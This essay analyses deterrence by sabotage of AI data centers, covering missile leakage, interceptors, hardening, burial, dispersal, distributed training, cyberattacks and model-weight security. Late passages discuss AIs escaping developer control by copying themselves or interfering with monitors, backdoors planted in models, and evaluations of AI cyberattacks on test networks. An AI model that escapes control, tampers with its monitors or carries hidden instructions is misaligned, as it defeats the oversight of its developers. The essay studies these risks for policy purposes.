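Every air defense lets some weapons through, which strategists call leakage. Suppose a defense stops each missile with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all ten missiles in a salvo is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so at least one gets through 65 percent of the time. An attacker who wants a 90 percent chance of at least one hit has to send 22 missiles.

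A single nuclear missile that hits a city is a catastrophe, so a defense that stops nine missiles in ten offers little security against a rival with a few dozen.

A large AI campus under conventional attack is better off because it has many buildings, and a conventional warhead will usually wreck only part of one. Suppose an attacker needs ten hits to disable the campus. It would have to send 100 missiles to average ten hits, and would still have only about a 55 percent chance of getting at least that many. To be 90 percent sure, it would need about 140. With 30 missiles, it would have a 96 percent chance of hitting a city at least once but less than one chance in a thousand of hitting the campus ten times.

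| Chance of stopping each missile | Missiles for a 90% chance of at least one hit | Missiles to expect ten hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 200 |

The defense raises the number of weapons an attacker needs by a similar factor for nuclear and conventional attacks. A nuclear power can easily spare 22 warheads, but it may not have 100 conventional missiles with enough range. China built most of its conventional missiles for targets in Asia, and few if any can reach Texas. Missile silos also benefit from a leaky defense, since an owner with hundreds of them needs only some to survive.

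Defenses lower an attack's odds of success and also make it more dangerous for the attacker. Delaney warns that the United States couldn't tell a conventional missile from a nuclear one, and this concern is much stronger for a salvo of 100 than for a salvo of two. An attacker that needs the larger salvo has to accept a greater risk of nuclear retaliation.

This advantage disappears if the attacker uses nuclear weapons, because most campuses could each be destroyed by a single warhead. A government that did this would accept far more risk than MAIM's proponents envision in strikes on data centers.

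The assumption that it takes ten hits is the weakest part of the argument. If every building depends on the same substation or cooling plant, one or two hits on it could stop the whole campus, and the attacker would again need about 22 missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations article lists integrated systems, size and fixed location among the characteristics that make data centers vulnerable.

The damage can also spread well beyond the point of impact. In Bahrain, the drone that caused the first outage did not hit the building. Yandex cooled its servers with filtered outside air, and specialists interviewed for an article published by Meduza said soot may have reached equipment that the flames did not. Carbon conducts electricity, so soot on a circuit board can cause short circuits. Owners can reduce these dangers by giving each building its own power and cooling and keeping the buildings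 far apart, but this costs money and makes the site larger.

Interceptions aren't independent of each other either. If a radar breaks down, every missile in the salvo has a better chance of getting through. In an extreme case, a defense might work perfectly on nine days out of ten and fail completely on the tenth. It would still stop 90 percent of missiles on average, but an attacker who sent ten missiles on a random day would have a 10 percent chance of landing all of them, compared with one in ten billion if the interceptions were independent. Real defenses are somewhere between these two cases, so the campus is less safe than the table implies, and its owner can't easily find out by how much before an attack.

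### How quickly interceptors run out

The table also assumes that defenders never run out of interceptors. Suppose a site has 60, and the crew fires two at each missile for a combined 90 percent chance of stopping it. The first 30 missiles use up the supply and score three hits on average. Nothing intercepts the next seven, so the attacker can expect ten hits from 37 missiles, rather than the 100 it would need if the interceptors were unlimited.

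Defenders in the Gulf war fired enough interceptors to exhaust such a site's supply many times over. Later in the war, Aletihad reported that Emirati defenses had engaged 457 ballistic missiles, 19 cruise missiles and 2,038 drones. If they fired two interceptors at each ballistic missile, as air defense crews often do, they used more than 900 on those alone. Lockheed Martin built only about 600 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, for all its customers.

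Those interceptors cost roughly $4 million each. Firing two at each of 100 missiles aimed at a campus would take 200 interceptors, at a cost of $800 million, plus radars, launchers and crews. But industry estimates put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at around $50 billion, most of it for chips, so the interceptors would add less than 2 percent. Production is the bigger obstacle. Defending ten campuses this way would take 2,000 interceptors, more than three years' output at the 2025 rate, and armies that have just fought a war want to replace the ones they used.

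A conventional attacker may not have the cost advantage that McNamara expected the Soviets to have. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that an American hypersonic glide missile would cost about $40 million, five times as much as two Patriot interceptors. But an Iranian attack drone probably costs tens of thousands of dollars, so nobody can afford to shoot down thousands of them with Patriots. Defenders need guns, jammers and cheap interceptor drones to stop them, and a country that uses expensive missiles against drones may have none left when ballistic missiles arrive.

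Air defenses can stop some hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss these tradeoffs because they think nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from such missiles, but that claim is too sweeping. Hypersonic means faster than five times the speed of sound, and many ordinary ballistic missiles are that fast. According to Aletihad, only two of the first 262 ballistic missiles that the UAE detected struck its territory, while 19 fell into the sea and defenders destroyed the rest. Ukraine has used Patriots since 2023 to shoot down the Kinzhal, a missile that Russia advertises as hypersonic.

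The claim is much stronger for gliders that maneuver over long distances, since no country has shown in combat that it can reliably stop them. A Patriot battery might not stop them, and then the $800 million would buy much less protection than the table shows. The claim is also true of most American data centers today because they have no interceptors nearby. But a government that already owns a battery can move it to a data center in days or weeks, which gives a rival far less time to attack before the defenses are ready than years of digging would.

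### Making buildings harder to disable

Philip Wray, who insures property at MSIG USA, told CNN that data centers are effectively giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment, and that owners can't do much to harden them against bombs and drones. That is true of existing buildings with thin walls and light roofs, but less true of new ones. It also leaves out how much of the damage in 2026 came from fire, smoke, water and lost power.

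Ukraine has more experience than any other country with protecting large industrial sites from drones. It has put gabions (wire baskets filled with stone) and concrete shelters around important transformers. These barriers stop fragments and can survive some drone hits, but not a direct hit from a large missile. A data center could protect its substation the same way. It could also divide its halls with fire-resistant walls, and it could put a screen or second roof above the main roof so that a drone explodes before reaching the servers.

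Liquid cooling should also help. The specialists in Meduza's article say that it protects equipment in a fire better than cooling with outside air does. Yandex had begun introducing it in the summer of 2026 but had probably not finished. The newest AI chips run so hot that most of their owners have to use liquid cooling anyway, so frontier data centers get this protection at no extra cost. The heat still has to leave the building through fans or cooling towers, which stand outside and are hard to shelter.

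Hardening and interception reinforce each other. If interceptors stop 90 percent of missiles and better walls raise the number of hits needed from ten to 20, the attacker must send 200 missiles to expect success. The attacker would need only 100 against the interceptors alone and 20 against the better walls alone.

Ordinary hardening works best against weak attackers. A concrete shelter that stops a small drone may not make much difference to a missile with a half-ton warhead, so it protects a data center from terrorists and from a country like Iran but hardly reduces the chance that a Chinese or American attack would succeed. This helps anyone who wants to keep MAIM's threat of sabotage while protecting data centers from other attackers. A fire wall would also be hard to describe as the "drastic escalation" that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid.

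### Putting a gigawatt of chips underground

MAIM's proponents worry more about burial than any other kind of fortification, but they also think it is impractical. Hendrycks and colleagues say an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as a standard one, and its total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. They also say that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult and that a later tenfold expansion would be prohibitively difficult. In their view, insiders and hackers could still get in after the site opened. The paper cites no engineering studies for its time and cost estimates, but other underground projects provide a partial check.

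Underground data centers already exist. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof runs one in a Cold War bunker under Stockholm, and Green Mountain runs one in a former NATO ammunition store in Norway. The Lefdal data center, in a former Norwegian mine, houses the national supercomputer and has room for roughly 200 megawatts of equipment. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE has also been considering underground data centers since the Iranian attacks. The Scandinavian sites reuse existing underground spaces, and the two in Norway have cold fjord water nearby. Even Lefdal at full capacity would be only a fifth the size of a one-gigawatt AI campus.

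Engineers have dug big enough caverns for other purposes. The Robert-Bourassa hydroelectric plant in Quebec has more than five gigawatts of generators in a hall nearly 500 meters long, about 140 meters underground. Excavation would also be a small part of the total cost. If a one-gigawatt campus needed three million cubic meters of cavern, several times the volume of the hall in Quebec, and digging cost $500 per cubic meter, excavation would cost $1.5 billion. Even if tunnels, linings and blast doors raised that fivefold, to $7.5 billion, the data center itself would cost around $50 billion.

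Most of the cost of a project worth several hundred billion dollars would therefore be chips, which its owner would also have to buy for a data center above ground. Such a sum is within reach, since Amazon alone committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, according to Haranas. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that burial takes money away from chips, but it probably doesn't take enough to stop a determined government.

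The argument about cooling is stronger. Chips turn nearly all the power they use into heat, while hydroelectric generators lose very little of theirs that way. A site would need about 24 cubic meters of water per second to carry away one gigawatt of heat if the water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius. That is more than a third of the average flow of the Thames. A site beside a fjord or a large river could bring in that much water through tunnels. Most others would need cooling towers on the surface, along with power lines and entrances, and a rival could attack all of these without reaching the chips.

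Burial would still help, because the parts left on the surface are mostly cheaper and easier to replace than the chips. Losing its cooling towers might idle a buried data center for weeks or months, whereas a fire in an unburied one could destroy the chips. Whether burial defeats the sabotage depends on how long a delay the rival needs. A few weeks may matter a great deal near the end of a recursion but very little two years earlier. Large power transformers can take years to obtain, so an owner who buried the chips but kept no spare transformers would have wasted much of the money spent on burial.

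The estimate of construction time is plausible. Developers have built large AI data centers in one or two years, so three to five times as long would be three to ten years. Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow took about five years from the start of construction to the start of enrichment, and it needed far less electricity than an AI campus. Reusing a mine would be faster. The limestone mines under Kansas City already contain warehouses and some data centers, though they are only a few dozen meters deep and have no fjord water for cooling.

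A bunker's long construction period matters less if the owner can keep training models above ground and move the chips in later. The larger problem is the pressure on a rival to strike before the bunker is finished. Attacks on unfinished data centers have already happened. In October 2026, Ukraine hit one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, though as part of an economic campaign and not to stop a bunker.

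Fordow also shows how hard it is to judge how well burial protects a site. Western governments revealed the plant in 2009, more than two years before it began enriching uranium, but nobody bombed it until June 2025, when the United States dropped a dozen of its heaviest conventional bombs on it. The bombs did serious damage, but dropping them required stealth bombers that could fly over the site after Israel had crippled Iran's air defenses. China is not known to have a comparable bomber in service, and American bombers would face much stronger defenses over China than they did over Iran. A deep bunker in Nevada or Sichuan would probably be safe from conventional bombs for as long as its owner controlled the airspace above it.

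## Dispersal and the replacement of destroyed compute

A state can defeat sabotage even without bunkers or interceptors to protect particular buildings, if it has spread its compute over enough sites and can quickly replace what it loses. Wildeford and Delaney raised this problem for MAIM early on, noting that the victim of an attack could rebuild its data centers and move its training elsewhere. A policy against fortification would have trouble addressing this, because AI companies already build quickly and across many sites for commercial reasons.

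### How new construction makes up for losses

When a country's compute is growing fast, most of what it will have in a few years doesn't exist yet, so nobody can bomb it. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest in 2026, has about 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

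Suppose a country's compute doubles every year and a rival destroys 90 percent of it at once. If construction stays on schedule, the country has (2^*t* − 0.9) times its original compute *t* years after the attack. It recovers its original compute in about 11 months. A project that needs eight times that amount would have had to wait three years without the attack, and the attack delays it by only about two months.

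Suppose the rival destroys the factories that make the chips instead of the data centers, and production stops for two years before resuming where it left off. A project that already has the chips it needs is not delayed, while one that needs more chips is delayed by the full two years.

| Compute the project needs | Delay from destroying 90% of data centers | Delay from halting chip production for two years | Delay from both |
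|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 11 months | None | 35 months |
| Twice as much | 6 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| Four times as much | 4 months | 24 months | 28 months |
| Eight times as much | 2 months | 24 months | 26 months |

This arithmetic leaves out software, which matters a great deal, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute.

### Simulated strikes on American and Chinese compute

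In 2026, Felix Choussat published a much more detailed model of how far strikes would set back American or Chinese AI development. Its results are mostly unfavorable to MAIM. Choussat now works at the Center for AI Safety, according to AI Frontiers, but he made the model before he took that job.

The model begins with a target, the amount of effective compute needed to train a superintelligence or some lesser AI. Effective compute combines hardware and software, so an algorithm that halves the computation needed for training doubles the effective compute of the same chips. Choussat took the growth of the world's chip supply from a forecast by Romeo Dean. He used Epoch AI's data on individual clusters to estimate each country's share of the supply and how that share is distributed among sites. For China, he started from an outside estimate of about 14 percent of world compute and lowered it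 to 9 percent by the date of the strike because he expected the United States to restrict smuggling and other access to chips.

Choussat took the estimate of software progress from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, researchers find better algorithms faster when they have more compute for experiments, so destroying chips also slows software progress. Choussat then removed some of the compute and calculated how much later the country would reach the target.

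Choussat's minimal strikes hit either the largest data centers or the chip supply. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of present compute barely changed the schedule, because each year's new chips outweighed the losses. Attacking chip production caused a peak delay almost ten times as long. Ten or fewer factories make and package the most advanced chips, and he thinks destroying them would probably eliminate over 90 percent of new compute for years. But attacking chip production works best early. By the time AI is powerful enough to frighten a government into attacking, the other side has already installed most of the chips it needs.

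Medium strikes hit the data centers and the chip supply together. The peak delay wasn't much longer, but the attack stayed effective until later in the race, since a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones. In the maximal scenario, the attacker also destroyed 90 percent of the new compute that came online each month, indefinitely. This delayed AI development much more, partly because research slows most when it loses the last few percent of its compute.

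Even so, no scenario produced more than three years' delay when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. Choussat roughly estimates that kinetic sabotage in general would cause a delay of one to five years.

The victim can shorten the delay further by concentrating its surviving compute in one project. Choussat assumed that the government would give 90 percent of the surviving chips, and of all new ones, to the leading company, which would stop serving customers and use all its compute for AI research. This nearly cancelled the effect of a medium strike. After a strike on the chip supply alone, the reallocation could leave the leading company with more compute than if nobody had attacked, so a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might speed it up.

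Concentrating the surviving compute in one company could offset much of a strike's effect on that company's research. Suppose the leading company has a fifth of the country's compute and, as Choussat assumed, uses 37 percent of that to serve customers, leaving 12.6 percent of the national total for research. If a strike then destroys 90 percent of all compute and the government gives the company nine tenths of the remainder, it has 9 percent of the original total. By using all of this for research, it can do 71 percent as much research as before.

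An American government would have to deal with only a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Rivals already rent chips to each other. For example, SpaceX leases some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The economic cost would be large, though, because businesses and hospitals would lose the AI services that ran on those chips.

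### Whether a country would race on under attack

Choussat's most important assumption is that the attacked state keeps racing and pays for rebuilding on the original schedule. He admits that investors and insurers would be reluctant to put more money into buildings that a foreign power had just bombed. The 14 largest listed data center operators will invest close to $750 billion in 2026 (Lloyd Arnold, BloombergNEF, *AI data center build advances at full speed*, 2026). That is most of a year's American defense budget, so private money would be hard to replace. In June, Epoch AI expected the five big cloud companies' investment to exceed the cash from their operations later in the year. They would then need outside financing, which could become unavailable after an attack.

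A government convinced that it was in a race for survival might pay anyway. But the model shows only how quickly a determined country could recover, not whether it would still be determined after a missile strike. If Congress responded to a strike by refusing to fund new data centers, the sabotage would have worked even though the country could have rebuilt.

The estimated recovery time also depends on how fast compute is forecast to grow. In the simple example, if compute doubled every two years instead of every year, recovering from the 90 percent strike would take 22 months instead of 11. A country may also be unable to buy replacements at any price. Yandex, for example, may be unable to replace the Nvidia chips it lost in October.

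The model covers only attacks on compute. A rival could also kill researchers or destroy power plants and large transformers, which may take longer to replace than the chips. Either would probably lengthen the delay but would also mean a much wider war. The software assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The attacker gains less time than Choussat estimates if AIs on surviving chips can improve algorithms very quickly, and more if progress depends on enormous experiments.

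I find no similar weakness in his point about scale, because a more vulnerable AI industry would still have many sites.

 

By Choussat's conservative count, a strike would have to hit several dozen targets to cause a delay of several years, and a single target can contain many buildings. Leaders could more easily justify a small strike as a limited action, but it would achieve little.

Destroying the other side's compute would be harder for China than for the United States. China would have to hit far more sites, and its armed forces are much less able to reach across an ocean. Wrecking the supply of Nvidia chips would also hurt China's own developers, who buy or smuggle them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. American planners would have much less compute to destroy, although they know less about where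 it is.

### Training one model at many sites

Dispersal helps a developer less if training a frontier model requires all the chips to be in one place. Distributed training removes that requirement. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) defines it as training across physically distant pools of compute under one coordinator.

In the simplest version, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites combine the changes they have calculated so the copies stay identical. The difficulty is the amount of data they exchange. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 trillion bits. Sending that over a link of 5 gigabits per second takes 53 minutes, but a training step may take only seconds. Distance matters much less, since light crosses 4,800 kilometers of fiber in about 24 milliseconds.

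Engineers can install much faster links between sites or make the sites communicate less. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that lets each group of chips work for long periods between exchanges. In simulations with eight data centers, the method reduced the bandwidth required from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

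The method also tolerates hardware losses well. When the engineers deliberately disabled entire groups of chips, the others kept training, and the disabled groups rejoined once they were working again. Douillard's team had ordinary hardware failures in mind, but a training run built this way could probably also survive the bombing of one of its data centers.

Frontier models are far larger than 12 billion parameters. The biggest multi-site runs that companies have acknowledged are older and less well documented. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra at several data centers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*, and *Multicluster training* also cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a multi-site run. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says nobody outside Google knows how many sites it used for Gemini or how far apart they were. It also quotes an industry analyst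 who says Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers.

Developers could in theory disperse training much further. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, and concludes that it is technically feasible. If the sites were equal in size, an attacker that destroyed five of them would remove about 22 percent of the compute. Cutting the cables might be more effective, since nobody can guard their whole length, but crews can usually repair a cable far sooner than they can rebuild a data center.

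Dispersed training still requires enough chips at every site to hold the whole model. Adding sites brings diminishing returns, because each update draws on more data than it can use efficiently. Copies of the model also diverge when they are rarely synchronized, and good results with 12 billion parameters don't guarantee equally good results with a trillion.

These drawbacks matter less for a recursion, because the AIs doing the research can work at different sites and exchange code and results, which takes very little bandwidth. Dispersal may therefore suit a recursion, which MAIM is mainly meant to deter, better than it suits ordinary training.

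### Telling dispersal from commercial growth

Access to electricity gives companies a good reason to disperse their data centers, regardless of any missile threat. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) explains that utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one site that needs several gigawatts. Developers can also apply for many grid connections at once. Epoch AI's 23 hypothetical sites are next to gas plants with spare capacity, and a company might choose the same locations without considering MAIM.

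A rival would struggle to pick out a defensive program amid all this construction. BloombergNEF's Arnold counted 831 sites where data centers were under construction in September 2025. A twentieth data center in Ohio suggests only that its owner wants more compute, so dispersal is less provocative than burial, which suggests that the owner expects an attack. Dispersal also has no obvious completion date, so a rival has less reason to strike before some deadline. But a government could disperse its compute to race, and nobody would have grounds to protest until it was too late.

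A ban on fortification would miss one of the best defenses if it left out dispersal, but including dispersal would restrict where companies could build ordinary data centers. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that states might agree to keep their compute centralized so that it stays vulnerable. Those states would give up some electricity and some resilience against accidents, as well as protection from each other.

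### The large sites that remain

The best reply in defense of MAIM is that developers have not dispersed their compute very far. The five largest AI data centers listed in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, all in the United States, together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. The world had just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), though the total has grown considerably since. By September, Epoch AI had mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Texas has 15 of the sites Epoch AI covers.

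An attacker could therefore do a lot of damage with a short target list, but would probably need a much longer one to destroy 90 percent of a country's compute. The data also provide little information about China, since only three of the 86 sites are Chinese, as Globaia's *The Build-out* points out.

Hiding the compute would require much smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that foreign intelligence services can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, that detection is uncertain at 1,000, and that it may become quite difficult below 100. Splitting Colossus 2 into sites of 10,000 would produce almost 150 data centers that a rival could probably still find. Sites of 1,000 might escape notice, but the owner would need nearly 1,500 of them and would have to keep their builders,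 suppliers and electricity bills secret.

A state also could not easily hide a frontier project among volunteers' computers. Training over the open internet has been growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that it is unlikely to reach a frontier amount of compute this decade. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, so sending one copy of the trillion-parameter model would take three days.

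But dispersal can defeat sabotage without hiding anything. A rival that knows where every data center is still has to hit enough of them, and the ones it misses may be very useful. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month in late 2025. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models need more compute, but one surviving site of that size could keep a serious research program going.

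### How much delay a rival needs

If sabotage only delays the leader, its value depends largely on how far behind the saboteur is. A state that is six months behind and delays the leader by 11 months can end up five months ahead, provided its own work continues at full speed. A state that is two years behind would still be 13 months behind after the same attack. The threat therefore works best against a narrow lead, although a wide lead is more frightening. In either case, retaliation against the saboteur's own data centers could cancel the gain.

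A rival that can't catch up might still want time for negotiations or safety research. Choussat doubts that the rival would use the time well. An attack would make the eventual winner more hostile, and the victim would probably move its best projects into hardened facilities under military control. In the earlier decision model, the rival loses 40 by attacking and 100 if the racer becomes dominant. An attack that merely delays the racer's dominance is therefore worthwhile only if the extra time gives the rival more than a 40 percent chance of escaping that dominance altogether.

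The racer's calculation changes even more. It gained 100 from success, lost 20 from sabotage and got 30 from holding back. If it thinks it would still have an even chance of winning after being sabotaged, its expected payoff from a sabotaged race is 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30, the same as from restraint. If it thinks its chance is better than even, it will race no matter how exposed its data centers are, and a ban on fortification can't deter it. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that deterrence will slow AI development more than halt it, because efficiency gains and distributed training make large sites less necessary.

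Interceptors can still matter here, but mostly near the end of a race. Suppose they halve the damage in the earlier example, so that the attack destroys 45 percent of the country's compute instead of 90. For a project that already has all the chips it needs, the delay falls from 11 months to six. For one that still needs eight times as much compute as it has, the delay falls from two months to one. Nobody would spend billions of dollars to save one month that early, but saving five months at the end of a recursion might decide who reaches superintelligence first.

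Defenses would also help against the attacks that cause the longest delays. Interceptors around a few chip factories could save years of production, though most of the best factories are in Taiwan, within easy range of Chinese missiles. And an attacker trying to destroy new data centers every month will run out of missiles much sooner if defenses force it to fire a hundred at each one.

Choussat doesn't think his results rule out AI deterrence. Cyberattacks or the threat of economic collapse might be enough to keep states from automating their AI research, but he says nobody knows how well either would work.

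## Cyber defense and the shift toward physical attack

MAIM's proponents would much rather sabotage a rival's training run with cyberattacks than bomb its data center. Hendrycks and colleagues call physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and want states to improve their cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles. Some cyberattacks leave few signs of intrusion, so they could severely disrupt a project with little diplomatic fallout.

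Cybersecurity therefore protects a project against the mildest kinds of sabotage but leaves it exposed to physical attack, the most dangerous kind, which is a problem that concrete and interceptors don't raise.

### How better security could bring missiles closer

*Against racing to AGI* argues that a state-backed AI project will probably have much better security than AI companies have today. The project could assign so many AIs to fixing bugs that even a foreign government's best hackers would struggle to get in, and better surveillance could make covert sabotage by other means nearly impossible. A rival that wanted to stop the project would then have only missiles left, a dangerously unstable situation. Even if some states could still get in, one frightened government without good enough hackers might see missiles as its only way to survive.

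Good security also keeps out spies, who might otherwise learn from internal messages that a suspicious project is harmless. Without that information, a rival government has to guess and may assume the worst. In the earlier decision model, this made the rival more willing to attack immediately.

The same model can show what happens when milder options become less reliable. Suppose the rival loses 40 by launching a missile strike, which has a 90 percent chance of averting a harm of 100, for an average net gain of 50. It loses only 5 by hacking, which works with probability *c*. If the rival hacks first and strikes only if the hack fails, its average net gain is 100*c* − 5 + 50(1 − *c*), or 45 + 50*c*. This is better than striking immediately if *c* is above 0.1. When hacks work 80 percent of the time, the chance of a missile strike is 20 percent. If better security reduces their success rate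 to 30 percent, the chance rises to 70 percent.

But this assumes that the racer goes ahead anyway. If it knew that missiles would follow a failed hack, it would expect a 93 percent chance of losing the project and would hold back. The danger comes from a racer that doesn't believe the rival would launch them. That mistake is easy to make, since many American analysts don't consider the threat of such strikes credible. A successful hack could correct it with fairly little damage, by showing that the rival was serious before anyone fired a missile.

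If the doubters are right that the rival would never attack physically, better cybersecurity removes the only sabotage the rival was willing to attempt, and the racing state can go ahead unopposed, without a war. People who think China or the United States would bomb the other's data centers should therefore worry that better cybersecurity will lead to missile strikes, while everyone else who supports MAIM should worry that it encourages racing.

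Iran's nuclear program offers some evidence about what states do when a cyber weapon stops working. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz until security researchers exposed it in 2010. The United States did not bomb Natanz until 2025. In the meantime Iran faced sanctions, assassinations of its scientists and more sabotage, and in 2015 it signed an agreement limiting the program. States that lose one alternative to bombing can evidently find others. But a recursion might take months, which would leave a rival much less time to try them.

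Cyberattacks may also be less useful than MAIM's proponents hope, even without better security. *Against racing to AGI* notes that even states with strong cyber forces have struggled to severely damage a chosen target, and that wars have produced few very destructive cyberattacks. If that remains true, a rival's choice was always closer to one between a missile strike and no attack, and good cybersecurity reduces its ability to sabotage a data center less than it seems to.

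### The five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand the routine operations of the most capable intelligence services, and level 5 is meant to withstand their top-priority operations.

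RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable, and that reaching it would take years of work and help from national security agencies. No AI company is publicly known to have reached it since.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue against trying to make AI companies secure against a superpower, which they say could take years of extreme focus. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would have trouble getting a security clearance. Removing these researchers would send talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. The paper concludes that the effort would be ineffective and self-destructive, and would increase the risk of escalation under MAIM. Only the escalation objection concerns stability. The others concern how difficult and harmful it would be to secure the companies, and would apply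 even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

Delaney makes the stability argument more directly, saying that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue level 5 security. In Delaney's view, weaker security lets rivals see into each other's projects and makes cyberattacks more effective, so sabotage is less likely to escalate to missile strikes.

The advice still allows strong security. A company at level 4 could stop most foreign spying but remain vulnerable to a government that made breaking in a top priority. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for protection against well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to release a model for ideological reasons, which is closer to level 3. Barnett and Scher say a sabotage regime requires the same compromise, with security strong enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other.

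### Who else gets in

A security flaw left open for Chinese intelligence is also open to anyone else who finds it. A criminal gang could break in to demand a ransom, and a terrorist group could steal a model that helps it make a biological weapon. If a gang ruined a training run during a standoff over Taiwan, American officials might well blame China, which would bring the two countries closer to war.

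A government that can steal the leader's model has less reason to fear being left behind, but Delaney points out that China might remain behind even with the same models because it has less compute to run them on. Theft also creates another copy that somebody has to guard. If each holder of a dangerous model had a 10 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among five holders would be 41 percent.

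Hendrycks and colleagues think a public leak of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than theft by a superpower, because nobody can take the model back. That is a good reason to prioritize defending against terrorists, but a weaker reason to tolerate theft by states, since the stolen model can then leak.

Security also has to stop AIs from escaping a developer's control. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. A developer that tolerates such weaknesses in its own network makes it easier for an AI to copy itself or interfere with the systems that monitor it. MAIM's proponents want to prevent a loss of control, so they can't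 treat lax security as a purely diplomatic concession.

Covert tampering is also hard to reconcile with that aim. The saboteur wants the finished model to perform poorly, but can't test the result and may damage the wrong thing. A model could keep its skill at planning and programming but lose some of the training that made it refuse dangerous orders. If its makers didn't notice, they would deploy a powerful but less reliable model, perhaps in the armed forces.

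Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden instructions in an American model, or just claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust the model with sensitive military work, which would make it harder to turn a lead in AI into dominance. A false claim would take little effort and would leave the model undamaged. But the Americans might dismiss it as a bluff, and a true claim would tell them what to look for. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that defenders use a similar trick, with companies announcing that their models contain hidden flaws so that thieves will be afraid to use them.

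### Cyber weapons that expire

A missile still works after its owner has shown it to the enemy, but a cyberattack usually depends on a flaw the victim doesn't know about. Carrying out the attack gives the victim a chance to find and fix that flaw. The discovery of Stuxnet, for instance, led Microsoft to fix the Windows flaws that the worm had used. Even an unused cyber weapon can stop working if someone else finds the flaw or the target replaces its software.

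If each secret flaw had a 10 percent chance of being fixed in any month, about 28 percent of a government's stock would still work after a year. If AI doubled that chance to 20 percent, about 7 percent would still work.

Defenders seem to be fixing flaws much faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system most data centers run on, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

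This weakens the case for asking companies to hold back on security. Their systems will not stay vulnerable to the same attacks, so a rival needs a steady supply of new attacks whether or not the companies aim for level 5, though AI can help the rival find them.

### How quickly AI is learning to attack

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organization, tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts.

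By November, two OpenAI models could break into a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from a security firm. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

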